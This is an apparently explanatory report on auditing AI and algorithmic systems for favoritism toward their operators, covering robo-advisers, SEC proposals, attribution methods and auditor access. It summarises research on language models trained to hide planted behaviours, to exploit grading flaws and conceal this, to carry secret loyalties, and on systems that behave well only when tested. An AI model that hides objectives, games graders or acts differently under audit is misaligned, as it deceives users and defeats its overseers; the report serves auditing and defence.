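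A review of X's weights also goes out of date quickly. A reply counted as much as 27 reposts in 2023 but only five in August 2026. By October 20, Musk had announced two more changes to the recommendations, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Musk promised in July that third parties would check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). A month later, X hadn't explained how it would choose the outside experts or whether it would publish their findings.

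### Dividing the credit among inputs

A learned system has no line of code such as "0.3 × margin" for reviewers to find, so they often turn to *feature attribution*, which divides a model's output among its inputs. A popular version uses *Shapley values*, an idea from game theory. It reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with the average change in output that revealing it causes.

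This works well when the inputs are unrelated, but a firm's earnings are usually related to other inputs. Suppose a model adds 12 points to the score of the firm's own funds, which all pay it 40 basis points, and 1.5 points to outside funds, which all pay it 5, so λ is 0.30 for both. If half the funds are the firm's own, the average bonus is 6.75 points, and the attribution has to divide Fund B's extra 5.25 points among the inputs. Each real fund would get the same score whether the model calculated the bonus from revenue or from brand.

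| Input the model uses | How the method fills in unknown inputs | Credit to revenue | Credit to brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | From any fund at random | 5.25 | 0 |
| Brand | From any fund at random | 0 | 5.25 |
| Either | Only from funds that match what is known | 2.625 | 2.625 |

The firm in the second row could truthfully report that revenue contributed nothing to the recommendation, but its clients would still lose the same amount as those in the first row.

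Filling in only from matching funds avoids that result but creates other problems. With 20 inputs that all track revenue perfectly, each gets about 0.26 points of credit, and none looks important. The method can also produce a false positive. If the firm's most profitable funds happened to be the cheapest for clients, a model that used only clients' costs would show some credit for revenue.

A reviewer can fix the first problem by treating all the inputs that track revenue as one group, which would then get the full 5.25 points. But if the most profitable funds are always the cheapest too, she can't learn which of the two matters, however she divides the credit. She needs cases where the most profitable fund isn't the cheapest, and if the real data contain none, she has to invent some and run the model on them.

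### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can explain its choice in words, but the explanation is another output and may not describe how the model arrived at the choice.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives strong evidence that what models say about their own behavior can be wrong. The researchers trained models to behave in particular ways, such as flattering users or promoting themselves, and found that the models often admitted it when asked. After further training not to admit it, the models did so much less often, but all of them still showed the behavior more strongly than the original model did. When the researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

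Those denials took deliberate training, which most companies have no obvious reason to provide. But a company that rewards its assistant for explanations customers like could get something similar by accident. An assistant can even more easily leave out the cause. In the flight-booking study, the models usually didn't mention the sponsorship when they brought up a sponsored flight.

The SEC suggested that firms build "explainability" into their black boxes. How much that helps depends on the type of explanation. A spreadsheet's explanation is the calculation itself, so it can't be wrong about what the spreadsheet did. An attribution chart can show zero for revenue when the model is using brand as a proxy for it, and a written reason may be unrelated to what caused the output.

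An accurate explanation can also fail to reveal the bias. For the model that learned to overvalue Fund B from old sales records, a correct explanation could be that the fund had a higher predicted gain for the client, which would just repeat the error. The SEC's other idea, running the system with and without certain groups of data, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model's explanations. A firm that only has to choose among a few funds could also just use a formula that its staff can read.

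### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can check whether an audit of a language model got the right answer if they planted the model's objective themselves, since nobody knows the true objective of an ordinary model. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was graded and to conceal this. Four teams that hadn't been told the objective then searched for it. Three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

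The four teams had different levels of access to the model. Asking the model about its objective did not reveal it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts, could recover the objective. Four teams and one model are far too few to establish which method works best.

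*AuditBench* is a larger test, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviors and planted each in two ways, by training on either example conversations or documents that described the behavior. They then trained the models to hide the behavior, also by two methods. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, succeeding if any guess was right.

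| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, from many varied starts | 53.2% |
| The model's answers after many varied forced openings | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| The model's answers after an internal adjustment toward honesty | 22.3% |

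The three best tools relied on a second AI model to generate the varied inputs. When the agent had to generate them itself, those tools were no better than chat. They also require more control over the text the model receives than a chatbot customer normally has, so the success rates overstate what an ordinary user could find.

Looking inside the models helped less than these rates might suggest. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than 3 points for models whose training had explicitly penalized confessions. Part of the problem was that the agent did not always use the tools' clues well. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to programming contests, which was a good clue because the model had learned to cheat on coding tests. The agent instead asked general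 questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such clues.

In one planted behavior close to operator favoritism, the model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that look inside the model helped. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This suggested a swap test to the investigating agent, which then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

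These success rates are generous in one way, because a real auditor couldn't accuse a company of ten things and count it as a success if one was right. Every model also had a planted behavior, so the rates don't measure how often the agent would accuse a model that had none.

Lamerton and Roger studied a harder case, models that showed loyalty to one politician only in narrow circumstances. Auditors who could see only the models' outputs generally couldn't tell them from ordinary models. Knowing whom the models favored helped, but the auditors still usually failed. Checking samples of the training data worked better, though it became less precise when the planted examples made up a smaller share of the data.

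An auditor looking for commercial bias can guess that the beneficiary is probably the operator, one of its affiliates or an advertiser. This helps, but she may not know which customers or questions trigger the favoritism, and the results suggest that knowing the beneficiary alone often isn't enough.

### Favoritism that nobody planted

These experiments show that a model can have a preference that direct questions don't reveal, and that auditors can sometimes find it. They don't show how often ordinary commercial training produces such preferences, because the researchers put these ones into the models themselves.

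Planted preferences may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a preference that developed throughout training could be spread more widely. A natural preference might also be hard to describe briefly. An auditor could guess "promotes itself", but her ten guesses are much less likely to include a slight tendency to favor familiar brands when a customer sounds unsure.

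In another respect, planted preferences are harder to find than accidental ones, because the researchers trained the models to hide them. A company that accidentally trains its assistant to favor its products has probably not trained it to deny doing so, so a simple swap test might be enough. Comparing ordinary answers, without special tools, revealed that some models favored their own developers.

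The company's records may be more useful than the model itself. People write the rule that scores a model's answers in training, or the instructions for the raters who do the scoring, so a reviewer can read these as she would the robo-adviser's formula. If the rule adds 0.2 points for every extra minute a customer spends in the app, she has found a proxy for revenue without interpreting the model. She would still have to test the model's outputs, because a model doesn't always learn what its training rewards.

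Data are harder to review than rules. Narayanan argues that they also matter more than code, because two models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. Individual example conversations used to plant a behavior can look suspicious, but individual old sales records usually don't. Suppose advisers recommended Fund B to 4,000 of 10,000 clients, although it was the best choice for only 2,500. At least 1,500 of those recommendations were wrong, but each came with a plausible reason, and a reviewer reading the files might not object to any of them.

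An auditor can check whether the firm's recommendations changed when its sales incentives did. If the firm started paying its sales staff a bonus for selling Fund B in March, and the fund's share of recommendations rose from 25 percent to 40 percent that month with no change in its fees, its returns or the firm's clients, the bonus is the likely cause. Any model trained to imitate those recommendations would learn the effect of the bonus along with the advice.

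## Removing the firm's interest and checking that it is gone

A firm that finds its own interest affecting its system's choices has to fix the problem and then check that the fix worked. The SEC's proposal left the method up to the firm but gave four main examples: end the payment or practice behind the conflict, remove the information about it from the system, keep that information but outweigh it with information that favors the investor, or assign trained staff to screen the output. The SEC also asked whether firms should have to test a system again after fixing it. They probably should, because each of these methods can fail without anyone noticing.

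### Ending the payment or hiding it

Ending the payment, or making it equal across products, is the most dependable method. If all three funds paid the robo-adviser's firm 5 basis points, the system would pick Fund A whatever the value of λ. This method works even on systems nobody can interpret, provided they respond to current payments and haven't learned a preference from old ones.

The SEC also suggested that a firm could stop its software from considering any investment that pays the firm a share of revenue. This is riskier for clients. In the example, it would exclude all three funds, because each pays the firm something. At a real firm, it might exclude the best fund for some clients.

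A robo-adviser could instead keep the payments and delete any data that would let its software tell which funds are the firm's own. Clients keep the full menu of funds, and the firm keeps its income. This works if the remaining data measure the client's benefit fairly and can't be used to infer what the firm deleted. Deleting data doesn't fix a restricted menu or a preset share of cash, because these affect the client whatever the scoring formula contains.

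### Counterweights and tie-breakers

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the firm leaves it there, but multiplies the client's benefit by a counterweight k:

S = kU + 0.5F

Fund A scores 60k + 2.5 and Fund B scores 50k + 20, so Fund A wins only if k is above 1.75. A firm that set k at 2 and tested it on these funds would think it had solved the problem. But if Fund A were only 2 points better for the client than Fund B, with the same gap in revenue, k would have to be above 8.75, and an optimizer with k at 2 would choose Fund B.

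In general, the system picks the more profitable fund whenever k times the client's loss is less than λΔF, where ΔF is the difference in what the firm earns from the two funds. The client can therefore still lose up to λΔF/k. The table assumes that ΔF is 35 basis points and that clients' losses from being in Fund B would be spread evenly between 0 and 100.

| k | Largest possible loss | Clients in the wrong fund | Average loss across all clients |
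|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 17.5% | 1.53 |
| 2 | 8.75 | 8.75% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.75% | 0.015 |

Doubling k halves both the number of clients who lose and the average amount they lose, so the total loss falls by three quarters. A large counterweight removes nearly all of the harm, but no finite one removes all of it.

Multiplying U by k has the same effect on the choice as dividing λ by k, so a firm that can edit its formula might as well lower λ. A counterweight makes more sense for licensed software, where the firm can add a term but can't find or delete the one that favors the firm. In that case the firm doesn't know λ either, so it has to test near-ties to learn how large k must be.

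To offset a firm's bias, the SEC suggested giving more weight to particular factors, such as cost. That can introduce a new distortion. Suppose one fund returns 90 points and charges 30, while another returns 70 and charges 15. The first is better for the client by 5 points. If the firm counts charges twice, the second scores higher, 40 to 30.

A stricter rule would rank funds by U alone and use F only to break exact ties. The client then loses nothing, however large the payments are. But exact ties are rare when U has several decimal places, which gives the firm a reason to round U. If it rounds to the nearest 10 points, funds worth 54 and 46 both count as 50, and the client can lose 8 points by getting the fund worth 46.

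### Staff who screen the output

Under the SEC's last method, employees trained to recognize the conflict would run the software and pass on only the results they judged free of it. The SEC assumed that this was impossible when software deals with investors directly, as it does through notifications and automated trading.

Even a broker's employee would find it hard to spot the bias, because a recommendation of Fund B comes with a plausible reason and nothing about it shows that Fund A would have been chosen at λ = 0. If the firm can calculate the unbiased pick to show employees alongside the actual one, it can just send the unbiased pick to the client. Staff are more useful for catching obviously bad results, such as a payday loan recommended to someone in financial trouble.

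### Why deleting an input can fail

The SEC noted that a firm hasn't fixed a conflict of interest if it replaces a factor that favors the firm with a proxy for that factor. A learning system can make this replacement without anyone deciding to.

Researchers who study discrimination have tested what happens when a company removes sensitive inputs from a large commercial system. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool found users who resembled the people on an advertiser's list. After the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued, Facebook agreed in 2019 to offer a version for housing, credit and job ads that didn't use age, gender, zip code or several other profile fields. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) gave both versions lists of 10,000 New York voters and ran the same ad to the resulting audiences.

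With a list of only women, the ad's audience was 96.1 percent women through the original tool and 91.2 percent through the new one. With an evenly split list, it was only about 30 percent women through the original tool. By that comparison, deleting the inputs removed about 5 of 66 percentage points of skew. Sapiezynski and colleagues attributed the remaining skew to data about people's behavior, which were enough to reproduce the pattern, rather than to a mistake by Facebook.

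In a 2022 settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to stop using the new tool for housing ads. It also had to build a system to narrow the differences in sex and estimated race or ethnicity between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who see it. The targets covered the great majority of housing ads. By the end of 2023, the difference had to be no more than 10 percent by sex for 91.7 percent of those ads, and no more than 10 percent by estimated race or ethnicity for 81 percent of them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Guidehouse, the independent reviewer, verified that Meta met its targets from May through August 2024.

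The settlement set a target for the result rather than relying on deleting inputs. An adviser could also set a target, but of a different kind, because nobody knows in advance what share of clients belongs in the firm's own funds. It could require that swapping the funds' payments or names change no more than, say, one recommendation in 1,000. The adviser would also have to keep the payment data for testers to use, just as Meta had to estimate people's race to measure the gap.

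Deleting the payment data also does not correct errors in inherited training data. If a model learns to imitate advisers who recommended Fund B too often, it can no longer use the payment data to predict their recommendations, but it is still learning from the same wrong recommendations.

Click data also preserves the old system's bias. Say two equally appealing funds share a page, and people click the top one 10 percent of the time and the lower one 4 percent. If the old system put Fund B on top in 80 percent of views, Fund B gets clicks in 8.8 percent of views and Fund A in 5.2 percent. A new model trained on these clicks will predict that people prefer Fund B. To avoid this, the firm could show the funds in random order for a while and train the model only on those clicks.

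### Telling a language model to disregard something

Some language models favor their developers' products without being told to. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave 13 models programming tasks that needed an outside service, such as translation or data storage, which several companies sell. Ten of the models came from companies that sell such services or have close ties to one that does. Six of those ten chose the affiliated services significantly more often than three unaffiliated models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When models worked as agents that wrote whole projects, the gap reached 39.2 points.

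The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to favor particular services. *The Invisible Hand* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind of bias, tested several such instructions on seven models and found that most didn't significantly reduce the preference in newly written code. The exception was asking for several versions that used different services, which lets the user choose but makes the model write much more. Instructions worked better at stopping models from replacing a service that the user's code already used. The more specific of two prompts written for this purpose reduced such replacements by an average of 19.9 percent.

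Telling a model to ignore something can also backfire. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without their race and gender. Adding those facts moved GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale, enough to turn a 50 percent chance of "yes" into 98 percent. Telling the model to ignore the facts increased the average shift to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. These instructions partly reduced the systematic preference for some groups, but they moved individual answers further from those the model gave when it didn't have the information.

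Christian and Mazor had more success when they let a model remove race and gender from the question and send it to a fresh copy of itself. The copy can't use facts it never receives. But when GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender, it left gendered pronouns in a third of the questions it sent.

A grading experiment shows the same difference between instructing a model and hiding information from it. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, chose the best of four answers to each question. A single model had written all the answers, but the file credited them to different models at random. Both agents tended to prefer answers credited to more capable models and, less strongly, to their own company's models. Telling them to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling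 them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

Instructions can help. In the experiment with the CEO's bonus, an instruction to ignore the conflict removed most of the effect. The user's request in *Just Ask for a Table* worked even better against sponsorship, perhaps because it gave the models a comparison to make instead of a fact to disregard. But hiding the information is safer where possible.

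The firm's interest can be only partly removed from a shopping assistant, since the customer has to learn the product's name eventually. One copy of the model could rank the products without access to names or payments, and another could then add the names. The part that questions the customer would also need to work without that information. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* also tested a more elaborate safeguard, which calculated a limit on the customer's loss, but it added little to what neutral questions already achieved.

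A model can also infer a hidden fact from other details. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on job applications. Anti-bias prompts worked in simple tests but failed when the tests included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent, in favor of Black and female candidates. Some models also became biased when the only clue to race was the applicant's college.

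Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal activity. They averaged the activity for descriptions of each group, used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race or gender, and moved the activity for every new case to the midpoint along that direction. This reduced the gaps to under 2.5 percent everywhere and typically to under 1 percent, even when college was the only clue. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, by under 0.5 percent for two of the models and 1 to 3.7 percent for others.

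A developer could try the same method with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a product pays the operator. It might work less well, because a model may represent "this pays my operator" less distinctly than it represents race or gender. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a model from another company usually doesn't have.

### Retraining and unlearning

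Betley and colleagues suggest that a bias may be hard to remove with reinforcement learning when no single answer is clearly wrong. In another of their experiments, they asked models for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one. One well-known paper suggests that people can reshape dull jobs to make them more interesting. Claude Fable 5 mentioned it in 50 percent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, and in 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Mentioning the paper is reasonable in both cases, so a trainer who grades answers individually has nothing to penalize. A developer could instead grade answers in pairs and reward the model for giving the same advice when the two companies are swapped.

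Some preferences are also more firmly established than others. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) asked models thousands of questions with no single right answer. When asked for a random popular butterfly, one model always chose the monarch, and still did 93 percent of the time when the question came up in everyday situations, such as decorating an invitation. When asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73 percent of answers, but in only 13 percent when the situation changed.

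Further training reduced deep biases, the ones that survived such changes, by 4.5 percentage points, and shallow ones by 10.3. Shallow biases were initially more than twice as common, so the gap may exaggerate how hard the deep ones are to remove. But deep biases were much more likely to match the model's preferences before it had learned to be an assistant. If a model prefers a bank's funds because the bank's name appears so often online, a small amount of corrective training may not change that. A developer should at least check the result with questions worded differently from those in the corrective training.

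A retrained model can also pass ordinary tests but fail in situations that resemble its old training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on code with security flaws, which is known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of ordinary, helpful conversation. The harmful answers nearly disappeared from standard tests. But when the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code, 0.41 percent of answers were harmful, about ten times the rate without that request.

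That is still a low rate, so the corrective training mostly worked. Diluting the bad data worked much worse. When flawed code made up 20 percent of the training examples, harmful answers stayed below 0.4 percent on standard tests but reached 22.3 percent with the code-like format. By analogy, an assistant trained partly on old sales scripts might pass a general test and still push Fund B when a conversation sounds like a sales call, so testers should include prompts that resemble the data they suspect.

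*Unlearning* methods try to remove specific knowledge or a tendency from a model without training a new one from scratch. They sometimes work well on bias. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reduced models' preference for stereotyped statements to around 50 percent, which is neutral, with little loss of other abilities. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that the benefit of removing stereotypes in one language carries over to some languages more than others, so a firm with customers in several languages would have to test each one.

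A model can also regain what it has unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that further training on seemingly unrelated material can cause this, and cites a case in which training on subjects such as chemistry restored a model's knowledge of business. Varying the repetitive sentence structure of the material to be forgotten made relearning less likely. Companies update their models often, and an update that has nothing to do with Fund B might restore a preference for it.

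A more thorough approach is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on an old one's outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that hidden abilities remained in models that seemed to have unlearned them perfectly, but that distillation discarded these abilities and kept the behavior the developer wanted.

Distillation can also copy a preference that the old model still has, even if the developer deletes every mention of it from the outputs. In experiments on *subliminal learning*, researchers told a model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model instead of the whole model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), published four months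 later, found that the effect can occur without LoRA and even between models with different designs. The later result suggests that a firm should remove the preference from the old model's behavior before distilling that model, and not rely on filtering its product names out of the outputs.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that testing the model alone can't establish removal from systems that also use stored memories, documents and tools. An assistant's model might no longer favor Fund B, but a note saved last year could still list it as the customer's preference.

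### When the outputs are fixed but the interest remains

Lange argues that even if a fix passes every test, the conflict is still there, because the developer still profits from engagement, controls how the assistant works, and makes every later decision under the same incentive. On this view, the duty of loyalty applies to the circumstances in which the developer makes its decisions, not to how the assistant behaves. A developer must eliminate the conflict if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from affecting its judgment, and if that is impossible too, it must stop the conflicted activity.

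Lange's argument also has a practical side, which holds even if a user who gets good advice has no complaint. A test shows only how a system behaves on the day it is run. Robinhood's order router picked the best wholesaler on its list, but customers lost money in the negotiations with wholesalers, where the people negotiating had the same incentives as before.

Lange proposes four measures for AI developers:

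- Separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design training and other features that affect users.
- Have independent reviewers check training and evaluation against users' interests.
- Record the reasons for decisions that affect users.
- Make identifiable people accountable for those decisions.

Lange counts all four as ways of neutralizing the conflict, because the company still earns money from engagement. All four also depend on engineers being able to separate engagement from what the assistant is optimized for. Lange concludes that if engineers can't do this, the conflicted activity has to stop.

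Removing the firm's interest from training may be less drastic than it sounds. A company could stop rewarding engagement in training and still offer the assistant. But it would still have a reason to favor engaging models when choosing which to release, so the other measures would still matter.

Separating teams also has drawbacks for users. People often return to an assistant because it helped them, so designers who can't see usage figures may miss a real improvement. The effect of separation is also limited because both teams usually answer to the same executives. It probably works best when the design team can still see usage data but no one on that team is paid or promoted based on engagement.

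### Changing how the firm is paid

A firm can remove the incentive by earning the same amount from every choice. Suppose the robo-adviser's firm passes the extra 35 basis points it earns from Fund B on to the client. It now earns 5 basis points from either fund, while the client gets 85 from Fund B and 60 from Fund A. Fund B is now better for her, because its only disadvantage was how much the firm kept. The firm could then charge every client a flat fee of 20. The client would get 65 from Fund B, more than either fund gave her before, and the firm would earn 25.

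The firm would still earn less than the 40 it made when the client was in Fund B on the old terms, which may be why it wouldn't adopt this arrangement voluntarily. The arrangement also works only when the firm's benefit is money it can pay back. SoFi couldn't have refunded the value of a successful fund launch to its clients in the same way.

Other changes leave some users worse off. If a broker gave up payment for order flow and charged $5 a trade, someone buying $200 of stock would pay 2.5 percent. Robinhood's customers with orders of more than 2,000 shares, who lost over $23 an order on average, would save money if they got the better prices available elsewhere. A ban on the payments would therefore tend to help large traders at the expense of small ones. A broker could reduce this harm by letting customers choose between the two arrangements, as long as it clearly explained the difference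 in price.

AI companies face a similar trade-off, because ads pay for free access. They mostly keep ads in labeled units visually separate from the answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, and Perplexity states that advertisers can't pay to appear among its related products. OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT by the view or by the click, so it can earn more from more views or clicks. Charging advertisers a fixed monthly price would weaken both incentives, but they would probably pay less, and free users might get fewer messages or a weaker model as a result.

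## What an audit would require

A firm that has changed its software or its prices to remove its own interest still has to convince other people that the change worked. Users can't check this themselves because, as Lange points out, they have no access to an AI assistant's training data or to the tests its developer runs. A robo-adviser's clients are in much the same position. An independent auditor could check, but only if the firm gives her enough access.

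Suppose the robo-adviser's firm wants to tell clients that its system does not put the firm's interests ahead of theirs, and hires an auditor to support that claim. The auditor would need six things, which the table compares with the SEC's 2023 proposal and current practice.

| What the auditor needs | What the SEC's proposal required | Closest current practice |
|---|---|---|
| A written standard of client benefit, with a threshold for harm | A written process for deciding whether the firm came first, with no number | "Best interest" duties, also with no number |
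| A list of what the firm earns from each option | A description of each technology's conflicts | Brokers' public reports on payments for orders |
| Logs of every option the system considered | Not explicitly required | Detailed records of customers' orders |
| A copy of the live system that she can experiment on | Tests by the firm itself | Outside safety tests of some AI models |
| Every version of the system | Dates of launch and of material changes | Version control, which most software teams use anyway |
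| Permission to interview staff and read design documents | Written policies and test records | SEC examinations |

### A standard written in advance

An auditor can't say whether clients lost out until somebody has defined a loss. For the three funds, the standard could be the expected return after charges. Setting a standard for an AI assistant is harder because, as Erickson notes, a user's "best interest" may depend on culture, and a loyal assistant would sometimes refuse a request. Erickson suggests that an assistant should disclose a conflict if a "reasonable" person would consider the assistant compromised. That test may be good enough for deciding when to warn people, but two reasonable auditors could apply it to the same assistant and disagree. An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by testing pairs of products that differ in only one way that matters to the user, such as price.

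The standard should also limit both the average loss and the largest loss for any one client, because the same average can result from very different individual losses. If one client in ten loses 1 basis point a year, the average loss is 0.1 basis points. The average is the same if one client in a thousand loses 100 basis points, which is $1,000 on a $100,000 account.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends that auditors be able to define their own measures instead of just checking the ones a company has picked. That is better than leaving the choice to the company. But if every auditor sets her own threshold, firms can look for the most lenient auditor, so a regulator should probably set the threshold.

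An audit needs a defined standard. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, requires online platforms to explain their recommendations in "plain and intelligible language." *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law doesn't define this phrase and that platforms and their auditors came up with their own benchmarks.

### Payments, options and versions

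A swap test can only swap payments that the auditor knows about, so she needs a list of what the firm and its affiliates earn from the optimizer's choices. The list also has to include benefits that aren't payments, such as SoFi's interest in a successful fund launch. She can check part of the list against the firm's accounts. If the accounts show $50 million from fund companies and the list explains only $42 million, she should find out which choices brought in the other $8 million.

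The logs have to include the options the system dropped before scoring. If a filter removes Fund A, a log of only the scored funds will show the system correctly picking Fund B as the best remaining option. Trivago's rankings likewise looked better when the comparison left out the offers Trivago had excluded.

The auditor also needs working copies of the system's old versions. A client who complains in December may have received her recommendation from a version that the firm replaced in March. With only a list of dates, the auditor could identify that version but couldn't run it.

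Interviews and documents cover the decisions people make outside the software. No test of Robinhood's order router would have revealed how the company negotiated with wholesalers. Outsiders often learn about such decisions only by luck. Solarova and colleagues recount that in 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen released internal Facebook documents showing that the company's recommendations put engagement ahead of users' well-being. An auditor with the right to read design documents could learn about such decisions without relying on a whistleblower.

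### The records the SEC wanted

The SEC's proposal would have made firms create much of this paper trail. They would have had to keep six kinds of records:

- Their evaluation of each technology, including when they launched or materially changed it, how they tested it and what they found.
- Their decision on whether each conflict put the firm first, with the reasons.
- The steps they took to eliminate or neutralize conflicts.
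- Their written policies and annual reviews.
- Anything they told investors about their use of the technology.
- Every occasion on which someone altered, overrode or disabled a technology, and every investor's request to have it altered or restricted.

Brokers would have had to keep these records for six years and advisers for five. The last kind of record might be the most useful to an auditor. If an update moved Fund B down the rankings and somebody moved it back by hand the next day, an auditor could learn from the record who had objected to the unbiased result, or at least which date to ask about.

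The main weakness is that the firm would have written all of these records itself. An examiner could have read that the firm tested for conflicts and found none, but might not have been able to repeat the test. The SEC asked whether firms should also have to keep logs and training data, and whether that would be too much to store.

A robo-adviser could log every score it produces without needing much storage. If it scores 200 funds for each of a million clients every month, it produces 2.4 billion scores a year. At 20 bytes each, they take up 48 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. An AI assistant is harder to log because it has no fixed list of options. Its operator would have to save the conversation, the hidden instructions, any products the assistant looked up and the model version. The conversations can also be very private.

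The proposal also required firms to review at least once a year whether their policies were adequate and working. Similarly, FINRA, the self-regulator for brokers, already makes each broker's chief executive certify annually that the firm has processes for testing and updating its compliance policies. Neither requirement would produce a figure for how much clients lost.

### What each kind of access allows

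*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. The last column applies them to operator favoritism.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs she chooses | Swap names or prices and count the changed picks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as scores or probabilities | Detect an influence too weak to change a pick |
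| White-box | The whole model, including the ability to retrain it | Look for an internal signal that tracks the operator's interest |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Find filters, presets and training rewards |

Even a little grey-box access can help a lot. An auditor who can see the robo-adviser's scores can calculate λ exactly from a single client. When λ is 0.25, swapping the payments from Funds A and B doesn't change the robo-adviser's pick, but it increases Fund A's lead over Fund B from 1.25 points to 18.75. She divides the 17.5-point increase by 70, twice the gap between the payments, and gets 0.25.

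Researchers disagree about how much access is enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need black-box access at a minimum, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too weak for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and can't separate the model from any filters around it. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

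In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access helps auditors on three tasks. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

The first task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries and larger auditors helped most, and seeing inside the model added little. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, as is the share of recommendations that go to the firm's own funds. An auditor who can't see inside the model can therefore measure that share well if she has enough cases.

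The second task was to catch a company that answers dishonestly. When the auditor asked about one case, the company sometimes returned the model's answer to a similar case that had the opposite result. A robo-adviser's firm could likewise answer the auditor's question about a client who would get Fund B with the result for a similar client who gets Fund A.

In tests by Goyal and colleagues, auditors who saw only the model's answers did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Each auditor was scored by how often they rated a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.50. Auditors who had access to the model's raw score and all its internal layers averaged about 0.69. The models were tiny, with only five inputs, so these figures may not carry over to commercial systems. But the main result doesn't depend on model size, because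 the answer "Fund A" alone doesn't show which client it was really for.

The third task was to tell whether a large language model was lying. Auditors with 3,000 conversations but no access to the model's internal layers scored 0.90 on average, while those with only 100 conversations and access to one layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, the average rose to 0.98. But the average score of auditors with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. On one kind, auditors did worse with access to the model's internals than without it. A detector trained to recognize one form of favoritism could likewise miss another, so its failure to find any wouldn't be strong evidence that there is none.

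### Systems that behave well when examined

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. That holds only if the system can't distinguish an audit from ordinary use.

In September 2015, US regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized laboratory emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test but cut them back on the road, and there emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board.

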